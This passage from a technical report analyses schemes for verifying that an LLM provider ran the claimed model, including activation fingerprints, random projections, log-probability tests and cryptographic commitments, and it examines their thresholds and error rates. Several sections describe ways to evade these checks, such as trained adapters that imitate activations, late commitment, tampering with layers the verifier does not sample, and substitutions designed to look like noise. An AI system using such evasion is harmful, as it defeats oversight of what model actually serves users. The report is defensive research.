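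The verifier can detect the similarity only after it decodes the fingerprint and compares the recovered values with its own. A TOPLOC fingerprint is therefore more like a compressed sample of the activations than an ordinary hash. A search system can match hashes without accessing the original items, but a TOPLOC fingerprint is of little use until someone has recomputed the activations.

The other half of the definition, that dissimilar inputs rarely match, holds only for the activations that models produce. Two blocks with the same top 128 values would have identical fingerprints even if all the remaining 130,944 values differed, as long as those were smaller. TOPLOC relies on real substitutions changing the large values too. In Ong and colleagues' tests, changing the model or prompt always changed those values enough to fail the check.

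### What the provider commits to

Jaghouar and colleagues call the fingerprints cryptographic commitments to the final hidden states. Cryptographers usually require a commitment to be hiding, meaning it reveals nothing until the sender opens it, and binding, meaning the sender cannot open it to a different value. TOPLOC is not designed to be hiding. The coefficients are visible, and anyone who runs the same model on the same text can read the values.

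The name also does not mean that TOPLOC uses a polynomial commitment, a tool from zero-knowledge proofs. *Blaze* (Brehm, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes these schemes as letting a server commit to a large polynomial and later reveal its values at particular points. A TOPLOC provider sends the whole polynomial, so it has no values to reveal later.

Once the verifier has the fingerprint, the provider can't change any value the polynomial returns. The bytes alone don't show which indices the provider used, but the verifier chooses the indices itself by recomputing the activations. The provider therefore gains nothing by claiming afterwards that it used different ones. In the toy example, it could claim that its three largest values were 85 at index 3, 51 at index 1 and 49 at index 0, since the polynomial also returns those values, but the verifier wouldn't use that claim. The provider also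 can't hedge by covering extra indices, because it can choose the value of a polynomial with 128 coefficients at only 128 indices, and those choices determine all the other values.

The 258 bytes also don't include the prompt, answer or model name, so anyone keeping a fingerprint as evidence has to store these with it. They would also need the provider's signature on the whole record to stop the provider from disowning it later. The two sides also have to agree on which weights the model name refers to. An ordinary hash works for that, because a weight file should be identical everywhere. In the INTELLECT-2 run, each volunteer's machine computed the SHA-256 hash of its downloaded weights and compared it with a published value. This protected honest volunteers from being penalized for running a corrupted copy.

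When several parties share the work, each can submit its own fingerprint. Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2* (2025) describes a system that splits a large model's layers among several volunteers' machines, each of which passes its activations to the next. If the final output fails the check, the verifier checks each stage's fingerprint in order until it finds the first machine whose results are wrong, and only that machine loses its reward.

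The provider is committed to a fingerprint only once it sends it. Before then, it can build the fingerprint at any time, even by running the claimed model over an answer it has already finished. So the verifier must receive the fingerprint before the provider learns which answers the verifier will check. Otherwise, the provider could run the claimed model only on those answers and still send valid fingerprints. Even a fingerprint that arrives on time covers only the computation up to the last hidden layer, not how the provider chose each token. Karvonen and colleagues therefore call such fingerprints proof of "reconstructability" rather than "generation authenticity".

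## Other ways to compress activations

TOPLOC compresses a block of activations by keeping only the largest values. Activation-DiFR, a scheme from Karvonen and colleagues, instead reduces a token's last hidden vector to a few numbers, each a weighted sum of all the vector's elements. Both sides generate the weights from the same random seed.

### Random projection: Activation-DiFR

Let a be the provider's last hidden vector for one token, with D elements. The seed generates a matrix P with k rows and D columns, where k is much smaller than D. Each row has length 1 and is at right angles to the others, which makes P an orthogonal projection. The check has four steps:

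1. The provider computes f = Pa while it generates the token, and sends these k numbers with the text.
2. The verifier replays the text, gets its own vector â for the same token and computes f̂ = Pâ.
3. It measures the distance ‖f − f̂‖, the square root of the summed squared differences.
4. It averages the distances over many tokens and compares the result with a threshold set from honest runs.

Anyone with the seed can rebuild P, so nobody has to send it. With k = 8 and D = 4,096, computing f takes about 33,000 multiplications per token, compared with roughly 16 billion operations to run an 8-billion-weight model. The seed for P is separate from the one used to pick tokens, so the check works even if the provider keeps its sampling method private.

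For example, let D = 4 and k = 2, and let the rows of P be (½, ½, ½, ½) and (½, −½, ½, −½). If the verifier's vector is (6, −2, 3, 1), then f̂ = (4, 5).

| Provider's run | Activations | f | Distance between fingerprints | Distance between activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, other GPU | (6.1, −2, 2.9, 1.1) | (4.05, 4.95) | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Altered model A | (7, −1, 3, 2) | (5.5, 4.5) | 1.58 | 1.73 |
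| Altered model B | (7, −2, 2, 1) | (4, 5) | 0 | 1.41 |

A threshold of 0.5 accepts the honest run and rejects model A. Model B passes because its changes, +1 and −1, cancel out in both rows. Any projection to fewer dimensions misses changes in some directions. But if P is random, a given change is unlikely to lie mostly in those directions.

The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, from 1984, makes this precise. In a common form, it says that for any fixed a and â, and any ε between 0 and 1,

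(1 − ε)‖a − â‖² ≤ (D/k)‖Pa − Pâ‖² ≤ (1 + ε)‖a − â‖²

with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−k(ε²/4 − ε³/6)) over the choice of P. The factor D/k makes up for the length lost in projection. The probability does not depend on D, so longer vectors don't need longer fingerprints. To get the squared distance right to within 50%, with 99% probability, 128 numbers are enough whether the vector has 4,096 elements or a million.

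Karvonen and colleagues use between 1 and 64 numbers, and the lemma guarantees little for fingerprints that short. At k = 8 and ε = 0.5, the formula gives a probability below zero. The case for short fingerprints is therefore mostly empirical, but they can work because the typical error is small enough to leave large changes visible. The error is about √(2/k) of the squared distance, or 50% at k = 8. If a substitution moves the activations five times as far as the noise in honest runs does, the squared distance is 25 times as large, and a 50% error will rarely hide the difference. Averaging over tokens reduces the error further.

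Unlike TOPLOC's bytes, these fingerprints are close together when the activations are, so the verifier can compare them directly, without matching indices. The small values that caused serious problems for TOPLOC have little effect here, because an element that is 0 in one run and 0.0039 in the other adds almost nothing to the distance.

The scheme's two settings are the projection dimension k and how often the provider logs a token (every eighth one, for example). As with TOPLOC, tokens that the provider doesn't log can still affect the fingerprints of later ones.

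Karvonen and colleagues tested settings from one number per 32 tokens to 64 numbers per token. They count each number as one byte, so sending them in bf16 would double the sizes. For Llama 3.1 8B, 0.375 bytes per token (12 numbers per 32 tokens) separated honest runs from runs with an FP8 KV cache almost perfectly. The same task took 30 bytes per token for the noisier Qwen3-30B-A3B when the provider used A100s and the verifier used H200s. Across their tests, Activation-DiFR needed 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy.

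Those tests did not include a provider that designed its changes around P. A provider could do this because it needs P to compute f, and the lemma covers only vectors chosen without regard to P. Karvonen and colleagues argue that a provider with a degraded model can produce valid fingerprints only by running the correct model too, so it saves no compute. That holds as long as predicting the k numbers takes at least as much compute as running the correct model.

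### A trained network and a secret: SVIP

*SVIP* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) replaces the random matrix with a trained network, so the verifier doesn't need to hold the model or run the text through it again. The scheme is meant for marketplaces where customers rent computing from many small providers. The marketplace trains the networks and gives each customer a 48-bit secret, and the provider receives only an encoded version of that secret.

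The provider feeds the last-layer activations for the prompt, along with the encoded secret, into a small network and returns 1,024 numbers, about 4 KB per prompt. The customer's software computes a target of 128 numbers from the prompt and the secret. A second network predicts that target from the provider's 1,024 numbers. The platform trains this second network only on the claimed model's activations, so an accurate prediction is evidence that the provider ran that model.

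Without the secret, a provider could compute the target itself and search for 1,024 numbers that produce it, without running any language model. This attack worked 99.90% of the time. With the secret, a provider can still collect genuine vectors for a few hundred prompts and train an adapter, a small network that converts a cheap model's activations into convincing imitations of those vectors. The platform therefore changes the secret every 400 to 600 prompts. It also retrains the networks after 200,000 secrets, because a provider posing as many customers could learn to decode the secrets. Sun and colleagues chose both limits to keep the attacks' success rates below 50%, which is a loose standard. With 200,000 examples, the decoding attack recovered between 12% and 40% of new secrets, depending on the model.

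Adapters could also be used to evade Activation-DiFR, whose numbers are likewise a fixed function of the activations. This would probably be harder, since the resulting numbers would have to match the genuine ones to within the noise expected from honest runs.

SVIP rejected 3.0% to 4.4% of honest answers and accepted at most 2.4% of dishonest ones. (Sun and colleagues call a rejected honest answer a false negative, but this report calls it a false positive.) Checking took the user and the provider less than 0.01 seconds each per prompt. Combining 30 prompts would bring both error rates below 1 in 100,000, if errors on different prompts are independent and a dishonest provider cheats on every prompt.

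The test was easy because the claimed models had 13 to 70 billion weights and the six substitutes had at most 7 billion. The vector also covers only the prompt, so a provider could run the claimed model once over the prompt, return a valid vector and write the answer with a cheaper model.

### Log probabilities: LOGIC

A language model's output layer is a kind of projection, since it multiplies the last hidden vector by a fixed matrix to score every token in the vocabulary. *LOGIC* (Singh, 2025) uses those scores as the fingerprint. The scheme comes from Inference.net, a company that runs models on GPUs owned by many independent parties.

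For each token of the answer, the provider sends the 20 highest log probabilities, which take 25 to 31 bytes after rounding and compression. Common inference software can return these without modification. The verifier picks 10 random positions in the answer and recomputes the log probabilities there with its own copy of the model. At each position, it keeps the tokens that appear in both its own list and the provider's. It then pools each side's values across the 10 positions and compares the two pools with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between their cumulative distributions and converts it into a p-value. The verifier accepts the run if the p-value is at least 0.95.

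This cut-off is unusual. If the two pools were independent samples from the same distribution, the p-values would be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the test would reject about 95% of honest runs. It can work here because an honest provider's run gives two pools with almost the same numbers, computed twice, so the p-value is close to 1. The p-value therefore serves as a similarity score, and it does not give the verifier the failure rate for honest runs.

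Singh reports perfect separation and a checking time of 0.98 seconds. Honest runs of a 3-billion-weight Llama model scored above 0.999, an FP8 version scored about 0.15, and a 1-billion-weight model scored about 0.006. The FP8 version would have passed at the conventional cut-off of 0.05. Singh tested only these two substitutes, on two types of GPU.

TOPLOC fingerprints the prompt and every 32 tokens of the answer, contrary to Singh's further claim that it checks only the prompt and so misses a provider that switches to a cheaper model for the answer. Neither scheme detects a provider that runs the claimed model over text the provider produced by other means.

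### Committing first and opening later

The fingerprints described so far have to be small because the provider sends them whether or not anyone checks. A commitment can cover far more data because the provider later reveals only the numbers the verifier asks for.

A Merkle tree does this with an ordinary hash function. The provider hashes each item, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until only one 32-byte hash, the root, is left. To open one item out of 1,024, the provider sends the item and 10 other hashes, which the verifier uses to recompute the root. SHA-256 works here because it only has to stop the provider from changing its own numbers, though it is unsuitable for comparing two noisy runs. The verifier checks the opened numbers in a separate step, which can allow for rounding.

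**The whole execution trace.** In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the provider commits to activations from every layer. Once the verifier has the root, it picks a random path backwards through the network, moving from one output value to one of the values that fed into it, and so on until it reaches the input. At each step the provider opens the value and everything that fed into it, and the verifier redoes that one calculation with the claimed weights. Checking scattered values would be less effective because discrepancies between models show up mainly in the late layers.

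The verifier needs neither a GPU nor the weights. It holds a commitment to the weights and has to trust that commitment. The provider opens the weights on the path. For Llama-2-7B, committing took 5.8 milliseconds, verification took 12.44 milliseconds, and the proof was about 3.4 MB.

Anchuri and colleagues tested the idea on pairs of small image classifiers and on one pair of language models, the chat and base versions of Llama-2-7B. On 25 sequences, the average gap between the two versions' values grew from about 0.013 in the first block of layers to 0.267 in the last. These gaps show that the two versions differ, but the paper doesn't report error rates, so we can't tell how many honest runs a working threshold would reject. Their attempts to forge a trace for the language model also failed.

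A provider that cheats more carefully could alter a single value. In a layer with 4,096 values, a random path would have a 1 in 4,096 chance of including that value, so the verifier would need about 2,800 paths for a 50% chance of detecting the change. Anchuri and colleagues leave open the case where a provider can invent both the output and the trace of a language model.

An honest provider also has to store the whole trace until the time for challenges has passed. In the timing test, the trace has 192 matrices of 64 × 4,096 values, or about 100 MB at 2 bytes each. If the provider reran the model instead of storing the trace, a single difference in rounding would change a hash, and the provider could no longer open its own commitment.

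**Polynomial commitments.** *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) uses polynomial commitments, a cryptographic tool that TOPLOC's polynomial is easily mistaken for. The provider arranges the activations in a grid and finds a polynomial, with one variable per axis, that passes through all of them. It then commits to the polynomial's value at a secret point, which even the provider isn't supposed to know. The provider does the calculation using encoded powers of the point, which are published in a one-time setup.

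Opening a value relies on the fact that f(X) − y divides exactly by X − w only if f(w) = y. For example, if f(X) = X² + 1, then f(3) = 10 and f(X) − 10 = (X − 3)(X + 3), so the provider can send a commitment to the quotient, X + 3, as proof. If it claimed 11 instead, the division would leave a remainder and there would be no valid quotient to send. With several variables, the provider repeats the division for each variable in turn. The grid speeds up fitting the polynomial, which took 4.1 seconds with 4,096 values in one long list and 0.125 seconds with them in a 64 × 64 grid.

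After receiving the commitment, the verifier chooses some layers and recomputes sampled values in them. It can choose layers at random or favour those that, judging by their weights, probably have a large influence on the output. Baser and colleagues tested both methods against a provider that knew which one the verifier used. When the verifier always chose the influential layers, the provider could always avoid detection by tampering with other layers, but only 3.98% of attacks both escaped detection and changed the output. When the verifier chose layers at random, 19.82% of attacks escaped detection, and 10.62% both escaped detection and changed the output.

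They report a commitment of 2 bytes per token, 0.97% extra time for the provider on a 10-second run of Llama 2 13B, 12 milliseconds for the verifier and a detection rate of 96.02%. The detection rate depends heavily on their choice of attacks, many of which they designed to leave the last layer nearly unchanged. Oddly, their comparison lists 0% detection for sending the raw last-layer activations and 82.59% for TOPLOC, although a verifier with the raw activations could carry out TOPLOC's check itself.

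The scheme misses changes within its rounding tolerance or in layers the verifier doesn't sample. It also depends on an honest setup, because anyone who kept the secret point could forge openings.

**Sparse-autoencoder features.** In *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (Liu, 2026), the provider commits to a much smaller record from a single layer. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a long list of features, nearly all of which are zero for any given token. The provider keeps the 32 strongest features for each token and puts them in a Merkle tree, along with hashes of the prompt and the answer. The verifier opens random positions and compares their features with reference values from the claimed model on 96 known prompts, measuring differences on a scale set by the noise in honest runs.

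This added at most 2.1% to the running time when the provider processed 32 requests together, but 18.5% for a single request. The data sent came to 224 bytes per request. All 17 substitutes failed the check. The closest to passing was a small model trained to imitate the claimed model's activations, which scored 2.78 times the threshold.

Liu set the threshold at the highest score among the 112 honest runs, so none of those runs could fail. The claimed models had only 1.7 to 9 billion weights. The imitators were also limited, because Liu trained small add-on matrices for them instead of retraining whole models.

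### Binding the provider when it answers

What the verifier can conclude from any of these checks depends on when the provider commits to its numbers and what the verifier has to trust.

| Scheme | Sent with the answer | Revealed on request | What the verifier relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation-DiFR | k numbers per logged token | nothing | its own copy of the model |
| SVIP | 1,024 numbers per prompt | nothing | the platform's networks and secrets |
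| LOGIC | 20 log probabilities per token | nothing | its own copy of the model |
| Execution trace | Merkle root | activations and weights on a random path | a correct commitment to the weights |
| TensorCommitments | root of polynomial commitments | values in selected layers | the weights and an honest setup |
| Autoencoder features | Merkle root | features at random positions | reference values from the claimed model |

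Suppose a provider answers a million requests with a cheap model, and the verifier later asks for evidence on 1,000 of them. If the provider can wait until then to produce the evidence, it can run the claimed model on only those 1,000 texts and pass every check, for about 0.1% of the cost of honest service. If it must send a fingerprint or a root with each answer, it has to decide what to send before it knows which answers the verifier will pick. When the verifier checks one answer in 1,000 and always detects cheating in the answers it checks, a provider that cheats on 5,000 answers has about a 0.7% chance of escaping detection.

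Liu compared the two arrangements using 11 substitutes. In one, modelled on SVIP, the verifier requested the evidence after the answer, and the provider then ran the claimed model to produce it. This check missed every substitute, while the version with a commitment caught them all. The outcome follows from the set-up, because the verifier in the first arrangement saw only genuine activations. The comparison is also a little unfair to SVIP, since Sun and colleagues have the provider return its vector along with the answer.

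Even with early binding, a provider can serve text from a cheaper model and commit to features from a parallel run of the claimed one. But on the one serving system where Liu measured this, it took 97% as long as honest service, because the provider had to run the claimed model for every answer, not just the few that the verifier opened.

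## Acceptance thresholds and the substitutions they catch

Honest runs rarely match exactly, so the verifier must decide how large a difference to attribute to noise. Karvonen and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis test, starting from the assumption that the provider followed the agreed specification and that every difference comes from rounding. The verifier reduces the comparison to a score and rejects that assumption if the score exceeds a threshold. Rejecting an honest run is a false positive, and accepting a dishonest one is a miss.

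Loosening the threshold gives fewer false positives and more misses. *VeriLLM* (2025), which describes a scheme for checking inference on networks of independent machines, measures this trade-off for each of its four limits. These are the results for one of them, with the other three held fixed:

| Limit | Honest runs rejected | Dishonest runs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5.2% | 0.03% |
| 0.03 | 2.3% | 0.08% |
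| 0.05 (chosen) | 1.9% | 0.15% |
| 0.08 | 1.5% | 0.28% |
| 0.10 | 1.4% | 0.41% |

Raising the threshold from 0.02 to 0.03 more than halves the false positives and adds very few misses. Raising it from 0.05 to 0.10 reduces the false positive rate by only half a percentage point and nearly triples the misses.

Even a false positive rate of 1.9% can make most alarms false when few answers are dishonest. Suppose a verifier checks 10,000 answers, of which 100 are dishonest. At the chosen limit it catches nearly all of the dishonest ones, but it also rejects about 188 of the 9,900 honest ones, so almost two in three alarms are false. That is acceptable if an alarm only prompts a closer look. In the INTELLECT-2 training run, however, Jaghouar and colleagues paid volunteers for valid batches and penalised them for invalid ones, so a false positive would penalise someone who had done the work correctly.

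### TOPLOC's three limits

For bf16 models, Ong and colleagues accept a fingerprint if at most 38 of the 128 exponents differ, the mean mantissa difference is at most 10 and the median is at most 8. Their released software returns the number of matching exponents and the mean and median mantissa differences, but users have to apply the limits themselves. Because the software counts matches, the exponent limit becomes at least 90 matches.

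The exponent limit sits in a wide gap between the honest runs and the substitutions that Ong and colleagues tested:

| Comparison | Exponent mismatches out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Honest runs on different GPUs and parallel set-ups | at most 20 |
| Honest runs with different attention kernels | at most 28 |
| TOPLOC's limit | 38 |
| Same model with a hidden system prompt | at least 67 |
| Different model | at least 125 |

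A different model fails almost completely, because its largest values are in different places. Hidden prompts are harder to detect. In this test, the provider added one of three system prompts that the verifier did not know about, and the verifier replayed the conversation without it. The same weights were processing mostly the same text, so many of the large values remained. In the mildest case, 61 of the 128 exponents matched, leaving 67 mismatches, which is 29 over the limit.

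The mismatch limit is closer to the honest runs than to the dishonest ones. The worst honest run observed would have failed with 11 more mismatches, while the mildest altered prompt would have passed with 29 fewer. The mantissa limits also leave some room, since the highest mean difference in an honest comparison was 6.3.

Ong and colleagues also tested numerical precision and could tell bf16 runs from fp32 runs. This has limited practical use. It would expose a provider that promised fp32 and served bf16, but most services promise bf16, and providers would save money by serving FP8 or 4-bit weights instead. Fp32 is also an easy case because its rounding errors are so much smaller that a verifier expecting fp32 can set far tighter limits.

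Ong and colleagues report 100% accuracy in these tests, with no false positives or misses, but they chose the limits from the same error tables. Any exponent limit from 28 to 66 would have separated the honest runs from the altered prompts and models equally well. The 100% accuracy therefore means that the two groups did not overlap in this sample. Estimating how often the limits would fail on new data requires fixing them first and then testing them on other prompts.

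*Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (Chen, 2026) shows how much correcting predictions after a trial run can affect the score. Chen deliberately introduced faults into the arithmetic of an 8-bit model to test which checks would detect them. Before collecting any data, Chen wrote down which checks should react to each fault, then made three corrections after a trial run on two layers. For the full run on 196 layers, Chen reports both no errors against the corrected predictions and a 75% detection rate against the original ones.

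Karvonen and colleagues fit their classifiers on half of their tokens and test them on the other half. Because they split the data by token, tokens from one answer can land in both halves, which makes the test somewhat easier than one on entirely new prompts.

### What zero errors means at a million checks

A test that rejects no honest runs in a small sample may still have a false positive rate too high for a large service. If honest runs fail independently at rate p, the probability of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Zero failures in n runs therefore shows only that the false positive rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence.

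Ong and colleagues' hardware test used 400 prompts on each of three models. If each of those 1,200 cases counts as one trial, a perfect record rules out false-positive rates above 0.25% with 95% confidence. A service that checked a million honest answers could still reject 2,500 of them. Ong and colleagues made many more than 1,200 comparisons, because they repeated the prompts on several pairs of GPUs and compared each answer at several points, but these comparisons are not independent, since an unusual prompt may cause errors on every pair. *TAO* (2025), which checks neural networks against measured rounding errors, estimates false positives from 1,000 honest inputs. Even a perfect result on that sample would be consistent with a rate of 3,000 false positives per million. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million honest runs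 without a false positive.

A threshold set at the worst honest result leaves no margin for honest runs that score worse. If the next run comes from the same conditions as the previous n, it has a 1 in n + 1 chance of being the worst so far. The autoencoder scheme described earlier set its threshold at the highest score among 112 honest runs, so it should reject nearly 1% of new honest runs on average. TOPLOC adds a margin of 10 mismatches above its worst case. This must reduce the rate of false rejections, but how far depends on how often extreme results occur, which cannot be estimated from a sample that contains none.

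It also matters whether the rate refers to a fingerprint or an answer. TOPLOC produces 33 fingerprints for a prompt and a 1,000-token answer. If each one had an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of failing, and one failure were enough to reject the answer, about 1 honest answer in 3,000 would fail.

Evidence from real use is more reassuring. Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025) describes a run in which volunteers generated four million samples on 1,253 GPUs, from consumer 3090s to H200s. The company reports 37 false positives, each of which led to a penalty, for a rate of 0.000925%, or about nine per million. Chance alone could easily have produced anywhere from 26 to 51 false positives, so the rate is probably right to within a factor of 1.5.

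That calculation divides the 37 penalties by all four million samples. If the verifiers had checked only one sample in ten, the rate per check would be ten times as high. The run also used a later version of TOPLOC, on tasks that Prime Intellect chose. A verifier also needs to know how often the check catches substitutions, since a check with very loose limits would have a low false positive rate too.

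### Averaging catches what a fixed limit misses

Karvonen and colleagues ran the most detailed test of smaller substitutions. They used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B, with 2,000 prompts and answers of up to 512 tokens. Each model ran in nine configurations:

- The reference was bf16 on an H200 GPU with vLLM, a common inference engine.
- Four honest variants changed the GPU to an A100, split the model over four GPUs (on H200s and on A100s), or replaced vLLM with the Hugging Face library.
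- Four misconfigurations used 4-bit weights, an FP8 KV cache, a slightly higher sampling temperature or the wrong random seed.

The verifier always replayed the text in the reference configuration. It averaged the scores of a batch of tokens and tested whether the average was consistent with honest output. Before averaging, Karvonen and colleagues clipped extreme scores, for example at the level that only 0.1% of honest tokens exceed, so that one odd token could not dominate the average. The choice of clipping level could change the number of tokens needed by more than a factor of five.

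The measure of success is AUC, the probability that a random dishonest batch scores worse than a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A stricter version considers only thresholds that reject at most 1% of honest batches. Both are shown below for Activation-DiFR on Qwen3-30B-A3B, the noisiest of the three models.

| Tokens in batch | 4-bit weights, AUC | 4-bit weights, AUC at 1% false positives | FP8 cache, AUC | FP8 cache, AUC at 1% false positives |
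|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.991 | 0.666 | 0.921 | 0.512 |
| 2 | 0.9997 | 0.985 | 0.951 | 0.571 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.984 | 0.700 |
| 8 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.929 |
| 16 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 |

Karvonen and colleagues say in the abstract of their ICML 2026 paper that Activation-DiFR can detect misconfigurations with as few as two tokens. For 4-bit weights on this model, that is true by ordinary AUC, but detection becomes near-perfect on the stricter measure only at four tokens.

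The difference is much larger for the FP8 cache, where the ordinary AUC at four tokens is 0.984 but the stricter figure is only 0.700. If Karvonen and colleagues scaled the stricter figure in the usual way, the verifier would catch about 40% of the bad batches at false positive rates of up to 1%. Reliable detection takes 16 tokens, which is still a small part of a normal answer. On Llama 3.1 8B, about four tokens were enough when the fingerprint had eight numbers per token.

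These batches contain tokens drawn at random from everything a configuration produced, so they represent a provider that always uses the same configuration. Sixteen neighbouring tokens from one answer share most of their context and may provide less independent evidence.

Karvonen and colleagues also applied their averaging method to the largest activations, which are the data TOPLOC uses. They then calculated how many bytes per token each kind of fingerprint needed to detect the FP8 cache, with false positives again held to 1% and each stored number counted as one byte.

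| Target AUC | Llama 3.1 8B, H200 to H200: Activation-DiFR / TOPLOC | Qwen3-30B-A3B, H200 to H200: Activation-DiFR / TOPLOC | Qwen3-30B-A3B, A100 to H200: Activation-DiFR / TOPLOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.125 / 0.219 | 0.156 / 0.312 | 1.438 / 7.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.219 / 0.406 | 0.219 / 0.438 | 2 / 14.5 |
| 0.999 | 0.312 / 0.625 | 0.281 / 0.562 | 7.25 / 32 |
| 0.9999 | 0.375 / 0.75 | 0.375 / 0.75 | 30 / 54 |

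When the provider and verifier use matching hardware, the random projection needs about half as much data as storing the largest activations. When the provider uses an A100 and the verifier uses an H200, it needs 44% to 86% less data.

In this table, less than one byte per token of TOPLOC data was enough to detect an FP8 cache almost perfectly with Llama on matched hardware. A normal TOPLOC fingerprint takes up about eight bytes per token. Yet Karvonen and colleagues say that TOPLOC's threshold fails to detect minor changes such as quantization, while Jaghouar and colleagues say that TOPLOC proofs reliably detect quantized models.

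Separating the fingerprint from the rule for judging it helps explain the disagreement. TOPLOC applies the same limits to every model and checks each block separately, so the limits have to allow for the worst honest block on the worst hardware. A typical honest block is far below them. In Ong and colleagues' test of 2,000 queries, the top 128 values had 0.65 wrong exponents on average, against a limit of 38.

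Suppose quantization raised this average from 0.65 to 6, and blocks typically varied by about 3 from their average. Practically every quantized block would pass a fixed limit applied to each block separately. But the average over 100 independent blocks would be uncertain by only about 0.3, so a verifier who checked the average could easily detect the change.

Karvonen and colleagues' measurements are therefore good evidence that TOPLOC's data can be used to detect quantization. The evidence that its standard limits detect quantization is weaker, because Ong and colleagues' precision test compared only bf16 with fp32. A verifier that already collects TOPLOC fingerprints could keep the limits to detect large substitutions and also track each provider's average over time.

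### Substitutions close to the noise

A threshold based only on easy substitutions tends to be too loose for hard ones. Anchuri and colleagues recommend measuring a range of substitutes, including quantized, pruned and fine-tuned versions of the model, and basing the threshold on the smallest separation found. If TOPLOC had followed that rule and included a quantized model, its limit would probably have been well below 38. Even then, the threshold accounts only for the substitutes tested.

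Storing weights or cached values in 8 bits saves memory and changes the activations only a little. Karvonen and colleagues report Activation-DiFR's performance in detail for two changes, of which the FP8 cache is the subtler. For FP8 weights, some evidence comes from their companion test, Token-DiFR, which scores how far the provider's chosen tokens depart from the verifier's own choices under the same random seed. On Llama 3.1 8B, the 99th-percentile token score was 0.24 for both FP8 weights and the FP8 cache, 1.04 for 4-bit weights, and 0.00 for the honest reference. FP8 weights are therefore probably about as hard to detect as an FP8 cache, though token scores are only indirect evidence about activations.

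**Light fine-tunes.** A wholly different model produces at least 125 mismatches, but a fine-tuned copy can be arbitrarily close to the original. If the weights move only a tenth as far in the same direction, the activations also move roughly a tenth as far, provided the change is small. So for any fixed threshold, there is a fine-tune small enough to pass. Successive checkpoints in a training run such as INTELLECT-2 are an example of closely related weights. The distance between activations measures how much the computation changed, but it is a poor guide to how much harm the change can do, because a small change in the weights can matter a great deal. For example, the altered DeepSeek endpoint stopped refusing harmful requests but kept its benchmark scores.

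The lowest count for a hidden prompt, 67, comes from only three prompts, and a single changed word could have a much smaller effect, especially on tokens far from it. TOPLOC would sometimes catch such an edit because its fingerprint of the prompt depends on each value's position in the block. In Llama 3.1 8B, one extra token moves every later value by 4,096 places, so the verifier would look up the wrong indices and get arbitrary values, even if the extra token barely affected the model. Replacing one token with another doesn't shift these positions, and a provider could also leave the hidden tokens' vectors out of the fingerprint. In those cases, detection depends on how much the edit changed the remaining activations.

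A prompt can also differ by accident. Karvonen and colleagues used Token-DiFR to test five public services offering Llama 3.1 8B, and three of them diverged clearly from the bf16 reference. From the answers, they found that two of the three were using an older conversation template with an older system prompt, which probably explained much of the difference. An activation check would also react to such a mismatch, so the provider and verifier have to agree on the exact tokens that enter the model, including the ones the customer never sees.

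Some faults are too small for any threshold to catch without also rejecting legitimate kernels. Five of Chen's faults were in the final step of a matrix multiplication, where the kernel rescales its total and rounds it to bf16. Each moved an output by at most one bf16 step, and legitimate kernels can also differ by one step. Four of the five went undetected in every test. By contrast, when Chen gave the two kernels different inputs, the outputs differed by up to tens of thousands of steps.

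Averaging over many values can help detect a fault that shifts them consistently in one direction. But if a substitution produces the same distribution of differences as the noise between honest runs, more data of the same kind will not expose it. A provider could also deliberately design a substitution to match that noise, which would be harder to catch than an accidental fault or ordinary cost-cutting.

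### Which honest runs should set the threshold

What counts as "honest noise" depends on which machines and software the verifier accepts. Karvonen and colleagues compare two approaches. In matched calibration, the verifier uses the same GPU type, inference engine and parallel set-up as the provider. In pooled calibration, it collects honest runs from several set-ups and accepts anything within their combined range.

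This choice made little difference for the two 8B models. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, however, Activation-DiFR needed 80 times as much data to detect an FP8 cache with an AUC of 0.9999 when the provider used A100s as when both sides used H200s.

The Hugging Face runs were even harder to accommodate. They used the right weights at the right precision, but their average Token-DiFR score was 0.06, higher than the 0.02 for the FP8 cache and the 0.05 for 4-bit weights, so the honest provider looked worse than either dishonest one. When Karvonen and colleagues included these runs in the honest pool, the FP8 cache became hard to distinguish from it, though they could still detect 4-bit weights with suitable processing of the scores. They therefore left the Hugging Face runs out of their main results for this model. This is defensible if the specification includes vLLM. If it covers only the weights and the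 number format, a customer could reasonably call those runs honest, and the verifier would be rejecting them because they used different software.

Collecting more tokens cannot fully solve this problem. Averaging removes the random scatter between tokens, but not a constant difference between two honest set-ups. When the honest pool contains such differences, a substitution that shifts the average by less than they do can still fall within the pool's range.

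In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) found the same effect in a different setting. They examined files of quantized weights, which can differ slightly depending on the compiler and processor that produced them, and tried to tell these harmless differences from random tampering. With five pairs of build environments as the honest baseline, changes to as many as 0.2% of the weights could go unnoticed, and this share rises as the verifier accepts more environments.

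Pooling can also make a detector look better than it is. A wrong random seed or a higher temperature changes which tokens the provider picks, but not the activations for a given text, so Activation-DiFR should not detect either. Yet on Qwen3-30B-A3B with 16 tokens, its full AUC for detecting a wrong seed was about 0.87. Karvonen and colleagues warn of an artefact that would explain this. Their honest pool mixed several set-ups, while each dishonest configuration ran on only one, so a classifier could separate the two by hardware. With false positives limited to 1%, the AUC was 0.506, close to chance.

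The provider could declare its hardware and software so that the verifier can use a matching machine, or at least a threshold set for that set-up. This works well for a company checking its own servers. An outside verifier would need access to each accepted set-up, and a provider might declare a noisy one to get a looser threshold.

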